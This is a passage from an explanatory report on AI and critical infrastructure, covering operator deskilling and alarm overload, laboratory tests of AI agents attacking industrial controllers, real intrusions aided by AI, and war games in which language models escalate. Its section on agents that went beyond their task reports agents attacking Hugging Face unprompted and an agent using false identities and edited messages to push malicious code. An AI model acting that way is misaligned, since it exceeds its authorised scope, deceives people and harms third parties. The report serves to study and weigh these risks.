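Some clinics have measured doctors' performance before and after introducing AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. These doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

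The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other changes between the two periods could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may miss more, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than without AI in the earlier period, though chance could explain that difference.

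Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
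|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The result for the experienced doctors is less certain than it looks, because its margin of error includes a drop of about five percentage points.

Both studies could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final stage, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once people stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would matter on a power grid. If the AI failed without warning, the operators taking over would have been relying on it minutes earlier, which is closer to the situation in the Polish study.

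### Trusting a system that is nearly always right

People can keep their skills and still fail to use them because they trust the machine. Psychologists call this complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire to measure it, defines it as checking an automated system too little and so missing a failure or reacting late. Experiments have found complacency in both experts and beginners, especially when a system is highly reliable and does not explain its behaviour. In one experiment the paper cites, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

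Experience gives operators little reason to doubt a very reliable system. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes over-trust in systems that fail once every 10 million hours. An operator who works 80,000 hours in a career has less than a 1 percent chance of seeing such a failure.

The amount of help people get from automation affects how quickly they step in when it fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues had volunteers manage simulated air traffic with more or less help in spotting aircraft on conflicting paths. When the automation missed a conflict, volunteers who had been getting less help resolved it faster. Even expecting help may make people less alert. Budzyń and colleagues cite a breast-screening experiment in which doctors detected significantly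 less when they expected support from AI.

These findings weaken the case for relying on human approval. If an AI proposes a change every five minutes and one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator on a 12-hour shift reviews 144 proposals and sees a dangerous one about once every seven shifts. By then, the operator is in the habit of approving. Checking each proposal properly would take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

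### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

Alarms save people from having to watch a screen when nothing is happening, but in an emergency they can arrive faster than anyone can read them. On 24 July 1994 a thunderstorm disrupted an oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes how liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had closed, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid eventually overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas and could not handle so much liquid. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

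HSE concluded that the operators responded less effectively because there were too many alarms. A commonly quoted count is 275 alarms for two operators in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to read, check and act on, two operators could handle only 44 of the 275 in that time. They would fall behind even at a fifth of the quoted rate.

If an AI asked for approval that often, operators would have to either approve requests unread, which would remove the safeguard, or let them pile up, which would stop the AI from acting when speed mattered most.

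An AI could instead group the alarms by cause and show the operators a few likely faults. That would help if the grouping was right, but if the AI accepted the false reading that the valve was open, it could send the operators to the wrong equipment. They would need a way to check its conclusion, such as comparing the flow of liquid into and out of the vessel. HSE found that the refinery's screens gave no such overview of the process. Bainbridge mentions a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to displays, so that operators can still see them if the software fails.

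Better alarms might not have prevented the explosion at Milford Haven. It came about five hours after the trouble began, and HSE lists among the failures that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

### Matching oversight to the speed of the process

People can oversee an automated system by approving each action, by watching and stepping in, or by setting limits before it starts.

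| Form of oversight | If the person does nothing | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The action does not happen | Decisions that can wait, such as connecting a new customer to the grid | People approve out of habit |
| Watching and stepping in | The system carries on | Processes that take many minutes or hours to go wrong, such as filling a tank | Attention fades between faults |
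| Setting limits beforehand | The system carries on within its limits | Any speed, and the only choice when harm takes seconds | Limits cover only the mistakes that someone foresaw |

Requiring a human to approve the AI's actions is a poor choice where doing nothing is dangerous. If a grid is short of power and the AI proposes disconnecting some customers, a distracted operator could delay the action that would prevent a blackout.

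Watching works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

If a faulty controller lets the water in a ten-metre tank rise by half a metre an hour, an alarm at nine metres leaves two hours before the tank overflows. An operator who needs ten minutes to understand the alarm and 40 minutes to drive to the site would arrive with more than an hour to spare, whereas operators in the Iberian blackout had only 24 seconds.

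Bainbridge's advice follows the same reasoning. If a process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. When failures develop slightly more slowly, operators can gain time with responses they have practised so often that they hardly have to think.

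Setting limits beforehand lets people think without time pressure, and Bainbridge says they can be impressive problem solvers under those conditions. Setting the limits still takes a lot of work, as the building managers in the Trane cooling trials found. Owners can also combine the three forms of supervision. For example, a water company could let an AI adjust a pump within fixed limits, have an operator watch the tank level and require a second person to approve any change to the limits.

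### Can practice preserve the skills?

Defenders of human oversight reply that training can prevent much of this decline. Bainbridge suggested having operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Manual periods need not cost much. If an AI cuts a plant's energy use by 10 percent and operators run the plant by hand for one hour in 20, the saving falls to about 9.5 percent.

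The evidence that practice works is strongest for set procedures. In an anaesthesia study that Casner and colleagues cite, Boet and colleagues found that people retained complex procedural skills for at least a year after a single session on a realistic simulator. Regular manual work probably also helped the Ukrainian crews in 2015, though one case is not enough to tell how much.

Practice may help less with unfamiliar faults. In Casner and colleagues' study, the seven pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failed instruments no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, using simulated faults that the trainer knows but the trainee does not. She also pointed out that operators of the most reliable automated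 systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

In its summary of the Milford Haven accident, IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, recommends that companies document the response each alarm requires and have no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor. This advice is sensible, but it comes from one accident and doesn't measure how much better operators perform with fewer alarms.

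### From cockpits and clinics to control rooms

None of these experiments tested power or water operators on their own equipment. The most useful finding for such operators is probably that manual skills last longer than the ability to keep track of a complex situation. A crew that seldom runs the system manually would probably still know how to close a circuit breaker, but might struggle to decide which one to close next when restarting the grid after a blackout.

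The percentages are much less likely to apply to infrastructure operators. The Polish doctors found an adenoma in about a quarter of their examinations, whereas a grid operator may wait years for a serious fault, so the operator's attention could fade much more. On the other hand, Casner and colleagues told the copilot not to point out problems. A real crew might have caught some of the errors, but a small water company may have only one person on duty.

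Pilots also have to keep flying while they work out what is wrong. Grid operators likewise have to keep supply and demand balanced, but water operators can often stop a pump and rely on the water already in the tank.

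## AI as an intruder: laboratory tests and real incidents

An AI can also reach control systems without the owner's consent, either when a person uses it to break in or when an AI agent goes beyond its task. In laboratory tests, AI agents have carried out complete attacks on industrial networks and kept simulated processes in a harmful state. In real incidents, attackers have used AI-written code on working controllers, but no investigator has publicly blamed AI for physical damage or a loss of service.

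### Reaching the controls

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where attacks do no real harm. One range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

No model had completed Cooling Tower by April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced that month, got stuck in the part of the range that consists of ordinary office computing, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

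AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The newer version kept the same name, so an owner who watched only for new product launches would have missed the improvement.

Even a modest success rate can be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, three independent attempts give the attacker about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. On a defended network, though, the first failure might alert staff, who could then close the way in. Cooling Tower has no defenders. AISI also gives the models initial access to the network and does not penalise them for actions that would set off an alarm.

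Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested AI models as attackers on physical equipment in a laboratory in Virginia. The test network imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives, which included moving the arm. They had the network's address ranges but no engineering documents. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

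The models had to wait for human approval before exploiting a weakness or moving anything, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), so the results describe AI working under supervision. Booz Allen did not publicly name the two models it used, which makes the test hard for others to repeat.

Defences such as firewalls and separation between parts of the network slowed the models or blocked particular actions, but the models often found another route. In one run, a local-control setting stopped them from starting a motor remotely, much as the remote/local switch does at a pumping station.

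The supervisory system was a weak point because one gateway had live connections to 14 devices, including every controller the model had found. From there, an intruder could change the process and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Staff would notice only if they had a gauge or display that didn't depend on that gateway.

A fast intrusion mainly gives defenders less time to detect it. The intruders at the smaller Polish heat and power plant explored its network for a week. If they had taken 16 minutes, defenders would have had almost no chance of spotting them. The equipment runs no faster, so staff still have time to respond if a tank fills slowly, however quickly the intruder reached the pump.

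### Turning access into harm

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what AI agents can do once they have a network connection to a controller. The researchers connected four commercial controllers to simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a process with linked level and temperature, and four connected tanks. Each agent received the controller's address, a description of the process and the harmful state to bring about. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which stored values affected the process.

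Agents had up to an hour and 100 actions per run. A run succeeded only if the harmful state lasted for 30 consecutive seconds, according to records that the agent could not see. Five models each tried every combination of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

In 75 runs (31.3 percent) the agent sustained the harmful state. In 98 it never obtained a valid reading from the controller. In 62 it changed a value that the process used but did not cause lasting harm, although it upset the process for at least five seconds in 40 of those runs. In the remaining five, the agent read data but never changed a value that the process used.

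| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | Controller and process pairs with at least one success, out of 16 | Pairs with three successes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 (79%) | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31%) | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (19%) | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 (17%) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10%) | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5, the best model, accounts for half of the successes, so the overall rate of 31.3 percent is too low for GPT 5.5 and too high for the other four models combined. GPT 5.5 caused sustained harm in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, compared with 37 of 97 such runs for the other four.

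Most early failures involved two controllers, from Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. Only 12 of the 60 runs on each produced a valid reading, whereas nearly all runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers did. Zhou and colleagues also ran the processes on a software controller that used one common communication protocol. All 60 of those runs changed a relevant value, and half sustained the harmful state. An unfamiliar protocol can delay an agent, but Zhou and colleagues advise owners not to treat it as a lasting defence.

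More detailed readings from the process also helped the agents. In a comparison on three of the processes, agents that had already changed a relevant value succeeded 44 percent of the time with basic readings and 64 percent with detailed ones. Staff need the detailed readings to run a plant safely, so the practical remedy is to prevent accounts used for viewing them from sending commands.

A success at causing "harm" in these tests shows that the agent could push a process out of the range its controller was meant to maintain, but not that anything would have broken. In the single-tank test, the agent had to keep the level above 85 percent, while the controller's high-level protection started at 90. In a ten-metre tank, that means water standing a little above 8.5 metres for half a minute, which would neither overflow the tank nor cut off a customer. The heating test was similar: the target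 was above 130°C, and the automatic cut-out was above 135°C.

The gap between target and cut-out is a weakness, because some equipment deteriorates if it stays slightly too hot for days, and an emergency limit would not stop that. A separate safety system could still prevent an overflow or a fire. Zhou and colleagues did not test such systems, or whether operators would notice the change and take over.

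### Whether AI can replace engineering knowledge

Attackers have often found a way into a plant without knowing how to damage it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of about 40 incidents from the second quarter of 2026. In one, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, which required knowing how the system worked. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, could spread between computers, but the part meant to raise the chlorine and pressure only added text to a file.

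The agents in PLCBench made up for some of this missing knowledge by changing a value, watching the process and trying again. Wrong guesses had little consequence in a simulation. At a real plant, they might trip a safety system or lead an engineer to inspect the controller, much as a mistake exposed the attackers at the Saudi petrochemical plant.

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested whether AI models could plan such attacks. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best of ten models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts. Frenos gave the models the information they needed about the target. It acknowledged that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. It also acknowledged that the tests did not show that a model could find a target or carry out an attack without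 human direction.

By the stricter measure of "full success", the same three models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*. The 90 percent figure is a security vendor's score for plans written by unnamed models, which makes it much weaker evidence than a test in which a controller's output changes.

Frenos also found a large gap between these commercial models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2 percent, and the best American one scored 5.2 percent. The gap matters because a company can block a customer who misuses its online model, but it can't take back a model that someone has already downloaded.

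### People using AI against real utilities

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them, mostly AI-written scripts.

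In January the attacker, already inside the utility's office network, asked Claude to survey it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude identified one server as a gateway to the control system and judged it a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude then prepared lists of likely passwords and ran automated login attempts. Two rounds failed, and the attacker turned to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control system.

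The AI helped mainly by noticing the gateway and saving time. Dragos estimates that work on attack tools that would normally take days or weeks took hours. Dragos found no new techniques for attacking industrial equipment in the incident. A single password stopped the attempt, but the attacker might well have got in if it had been the factory default.

Dragos also reported that it had not seen attackers use AI that could disrupt infrastructure by itself. This judgement carries some weight because the company sells protection for control systems and would gain more from a frightening conclusion. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the American water sector's security body, agrees that AI-enabled attacks are "not yet autonomous" but warns that AI already helps attackers exploit common weaknesses faster.

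The US government warning *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026) describes attackers who got further. The agencies report that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. The scripts could read and change data on the controllers, and the attackers had done both. The main targets included energy, water, chemical and food companies.

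The agencies believe the attackers were mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption. They list possible consequences, such as damaged equipment, but report no case in which any of these occurred. They also do not explain how they established that AI had written the scripts. The attackers were still unidentified at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026).

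The government warning is more serious because its list of targeted models includes Siemens safety controllers and the S7-300, the Siemens controller used in PLCBench. The AI models obtained a valid reading in every run on that controller, and GPT 5.5 sustained the harmful state in all 12 of its runs. However, the laboratory controllers were deliberately left open to changes, and the attackers described in the warning depended on finding equipment that owners had left exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks.

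### Agents that went beyond their task

In Monterrey a person chose the victim, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, without being asked to. They did so during a cyber security test that OpenAI was running. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI abilities, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face is a software company, so the agents had no pumps or generators to control there.

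AISI discovered a smaller incident in its own laboratory on 28 July. It had run a cyber security challenge for AI agents 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the agents took against real people and organisations during ten of the runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone questioned the code, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and no attempt by the agents to escape the test environment or attack AISI's systems.

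AISI had created unusual conditions by giving the agents open internet access and switching off filters that normally block dangerous requests. Errors in the instructions also led some agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope, although others did so even with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. AISI acknowledges that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use.

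About 8 percent of runs included unsanctioned actions, but this figure is a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere. A single agent took most of the unsanctioned actions in one sustained effort. It also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

Neither incident is known to have involved a control system, but both are relevant to the risk of installing an agent on a utility's office network. Suppose a water company asks an agent to complete a report that needs last night's tank levels, and the usual connection to the archive is down. An agent that keeps looking for another route might find the supervisory system. A company can reduce this risk by giving the agent only the connections its task requires, instead of relying on it to leave the others alone. AISI drew a similar lesson and decided to restrict internet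 access and monitor its tests while they run.

The attempt to alter open-source code suggests a less direct way to break in. Many companies build the same free code into their products, so if the maintainer had accepted the change, it could have reached organisations the agent had never looked at, possibly including suppliers of industrial software.

### Comparing the laboratory with the field

| Case | Who chose the target | Closest the AI came to physical equipment |
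|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Testers | Completed an attack on a simulated control system |
| Booz Allen | Testers, who also approved risky steps | Moved a real robotic arm |
| PLCBench | Testers | Changed real controllers that ran simulated processes |
| Frenos | Testers | Written plans and simulated runs |
| Monterrey | The attacker chose the utility; AI picked out the gateway | Failed to log in to the gateway |
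| Siemens controllers | Unidentified attackers | AI-written scripts read and changed data on working controllers |
| Hugging Face | AI agents | None known |
| UK test runs | AI agents | None known |

Laboratory tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The agent usually starts with a network connection, nobody is trying to remove the agent, and it can make mistakes without consequences. An attacker who wants to empty a town's water tank has to get in, learn how the site works, keep the pump off for hours and prevent staff from switching to local control. Of these tasks, PLCBench covers part of learning how the site works and something like keeping the pump off, but for 30 seconds instead of hours.

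The tests can also make AI look less capable than it is. AISI limited how much text the models could process on each attempt at a cyber range and found that performance was still improving at the limit. Booz Allen's models had to pause for approval. An attacker could spend more money, skip the approvals and pair the AI with someone who knows the industry.

Evidence from real incidents has a different gap, because investigators can detect AI only where it leaves traces. Researchers could describe its role in Monterrey because they had the attacker's files. Without those files, the failed logins would have looked like any other attempt to guess a password. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the 2026 attacks on American water utilities or the British power plant to AI. AI may still have helped with some of them, since a command to a controller looks the same whether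 a person or an AI wrote the script that sent it.

AI can already help someone with little industrial experience find a control system and write working tools for it, and the best models can manipulate a simple process if the controller accepts their commands. Real incidents have not yet shown an AI getting past operators and safety systems to carry an attack from an office network through to lasting physical harm. Owners of exposed equipment have reason to guard against human attackers who use AI without waiting for proof that AI can carry out a whole attack alone.

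### What defenders gain from the same tools

Owners can use similar models to look for weaknesses before an attacker does. When AISI tried this on its own live systems, several models found and exploited previously unknown critical flaws, which AISI has since fixed. Having the models read source code produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise, so engineers had to check the findings. British government teams using AI to examine public government code made 407 security findings, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*.

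Other tools are designed for industrial equipment. UKRI's *AI chatbot to help cybersecurity teams protect infrastructure* describes ICSThreatQA, a University of Warwick assistant for people who protect control systems. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, is developing a program that uses AI to imitate an industrial network, according to DIGIT. Malicious software may then run as if it had reached a real plant, and staff can see what it does without risking their own equipment.

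These projects show that AI can find flaws and help examine threats, but none of them measured whether this reduced the number of successful attacks. The flaws also have to be fixed. An office computer can install an update overnight, but a controller may have to wait until the plant next stops for maintenance, and the US agencies advise owners to test each update before installing it. A small utility without a security specialist could receive a long list of real flaws and have nobody to fix them.

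Defenders do have the advantage of knowing their own plant. They have its drawings and passwords, and can run a model against a copy of the network without having to hide. They can also remove many of the weaknesses in these cases without waiting for a software fix. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory mostly used default passwords and commands the devices were built to accept, so an owner can make such an attack harder by changing the passwords, taking controllers off the internet and blocking remote changes to their programs.

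## Defence: satellite dependence, false alarms and war games

Armed forces have to assume that an enemy will attack their satellites and computers as soon as a war begins, and will keep changing its methods until something works. Armed forces can also make mistakes that are impossible to undo, such as launching a ballistic missile, which can't be recalled the way a power grid can be restarted after a blackout.

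### What jamming did to guided weapons in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced some of the clearest public figures on how weapons perform without a satellite signal. The Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre artillery shell, steers with fins, using GPS and an inertial measurement unit (sensors that track the shell's own motion). In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, described the shell as accurate to within 10 metres and reported that it was 97 percent reliable in trials.

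In Ukraine, 55 percent of Excalibur shells hit their targets in January 2023 but only 6 percent in August, according to the Kyiv Post. At those rates, the number of shells needed for each hit rose from about two to about 17. The figures come from confidential Ukrainian reports on nearly 3,000 shells. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the data for the later months were incomplete and Ukraine's summer offensive may have changed what crews were shooting at.

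The cause is in less doubt. Ukrainian evaluators relied on direct observation and blamed Russian jamming, according to the defence news site TurDef. The Japan Times (2024) reports that Excalibur shells worked well at first but got worse as Russian forces adapted, until Ukrainian troops stopped using them. A ground-launched American glide bomb had the same problem. Ukrainian officials said Washington had stopped sending Excalibur shells.

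Designers had a good reason to rely on GPS. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* traces the JDAM, a guidance kit for aircraft bombs, to the 1991 Gulf War, after which American forces wanted a precise weapon that worked in any weather. Cloud and smoke can block the laser beam that guides some other bombs, but they don't block GPS. However, relying on GPS made the weapon more vulnerable to an enemy with a transmitter that could jam the signal.

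### Protected signals and other ways to navigate

American military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals. An enemy without the key cannot forge a convincing signal, so encryption is a strong defence against spoofing, though an enemy can still record the real signal and rebroadcast it after a delay. Encryption does much less against jamming, because an enemy can drown out the signal with noise without having the key. A newer military signal, M-code, lets the United States transmit at higher power and jam civilian GPS in an area without blocking its own receivers.

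Higher power helps because a jammer's strength falls with the square of distance. With a clear line of sight,

jamming radius ∝ √(jammer power ÷ satellite signal power)

If a jammer can block a receiver 50 kilometres away, a satellite signal 100 times stronger cuts the jammer's range to 5 kilometres. The enemy can restore that range with a jammer 100 times more powerful, but a more powerful transmitter is easier to find and destroy. Antennas that ignore signals from the jammer's direction also reduce its range.

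A weapon can also carry on with its inertial sensors. Their error grows with time:

position error = speed error × time + ½ × acceleration error × time²

In an invented example, a shell's estimate of its speed is off by 0.5 metres a second and its estimate of its acceleration by 0.01 metres a second squared. If it loses GPS for the last 10 seconds of flight, it misses by 5.5 metres and may still destroy a gun. If it flies for 60 seconds without GPS, it misses by 48 metres.

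Some cruise missiles correct this drift by comparing the ground below with a stored map, and some submarine-launched nuclear missiles correct it by sighting stars. Long-range nuclear missiles do not need GPS to reach their targets, so jamming it would not disarm a nuclear power.

None of these methods replaces a lost communications link. Ukrainian forces saw this again in October 2026, when restrictions on Starlink cut off their drones. A drone that can recognise its target with an onboard camera and a trained model can finish an attack without its pilot, so jamming gives armies a strong practical reason to hand part of the targeting to AI. Passing trials may not show that such AI will work in combat. The Excalibur shell passed its trials, then failed against an opponent who had months to study it.

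### American false alarms, 1979 and 1980

During the Cold War, American heat-sensing satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. Radars gave about 15 minutes, or as little as three for missiles from submarines close to the coast. From 1972, NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, linked these sensors through computers at its headquarters in Colorado. The computers sent their results to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

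On 9 November 1979, screens at all three places showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, explains that NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, which press reports had blamed on someone loading the wrong tape.

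Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reportedly got a call from his military assistant saying that 250 missiles were on their way, and then another saying there were 2,200. He believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before he meant to wake Carter, the assistant called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

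This story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. UPI (2019) also puts the November alarm at 3 a.m., but other accounts place it in mid-morning, so the night-time call may have been about the alarm of 3 June 1980.

NORAD's computer routinely sent the other commands a message reporting "000" missiles. On June 3, 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip apparently replaced some of the zeros with twos. The nuclear weapons analyst Stephen Schwartz writes in the thread *On June 3, 1980, warning displays at the Strategic Air Command* that the screens showed two incoming missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and called it a false alarm after about three minutes.

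The same thing happened three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that some crews started their engines again. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that more false alerts were possible. In the memo that Time quotes, however, he saw "no chance" of an irreversible act based on ambiguous computer data, because he relied on the people who read the data.

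### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, about three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction.

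Petrov later said he doubted the warning because a real first strike was unlikely to begin with five missiles, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from his own recollections. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the report too.

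| Alarm | What the computers reported | Who doubted it | Grounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive attack, 2,200 missiles by one account | Officers at the warning centres | Satellites and radars showed no launches | About six minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200 | NORAD duty officers | Satellites and radars showed no launches | About three minutes |
| 26 September 1983 | One missile, then four more | Petrov | Too few missiles, an unproven system, no radar confirmation | A few minutes |

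### Why people were right to doubt the screens

In both American cases the officers could check separate sensors, much as telephone calls from neighbouring companies eventually alerted the Ohio grid operators in 2003. A simple program that required two independent sensors to agree would also have rejected those alarms. The two cases are therefore better evidence for keeping independent sources of information than for the view that people have better judgement than computers.

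Petrov's case depends more on judgement. He knew how a war might start, and no sensor could have told him that. But background knowledge can also mislead. If a warning system catches every real attack,

chance that an alarm is real = expected attacks ÷ (expected attacks + expected false alarms)

The United States had four known false alarms in the seven months to June 1980, counting a minor one on 28 May, or about seven a year. If the chance of a Soviet attack was 1 in 1,000 a year, only about one alarm in 7,000 would have been real, and an officer could safely doubt any of them. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 10 percent in a single week, an alarm that week would have about a 43 percent chance of being real, even though the rate of false alarms had not changed.

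Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, made a similar argument without the numbers. He warned that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with serious tension with Moscow or a Soviet missile test. He also criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the way they had designed the system.

None of the known false alarms led to a launch, but there were too few to show how often people would make the right decision.

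### Language models as national leaders

There are no real cases of AI advising a leader in a nuclear crisis, so researchers use war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of one language model in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. They tested five models this way, running each ten times in each of three starting scenarios: a neutral setting, an invasion and a cyber-attack.

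The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Posturing scored 4 and a violent attack 28. All five models escalated early on, and none had de-escalated significantly by the end. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral setting rose from about 10 to 26.

Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in the neutral setting, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any setting. A version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time. All of these models are now obsolete, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

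Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of making a nuclear-level move more severe than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident.

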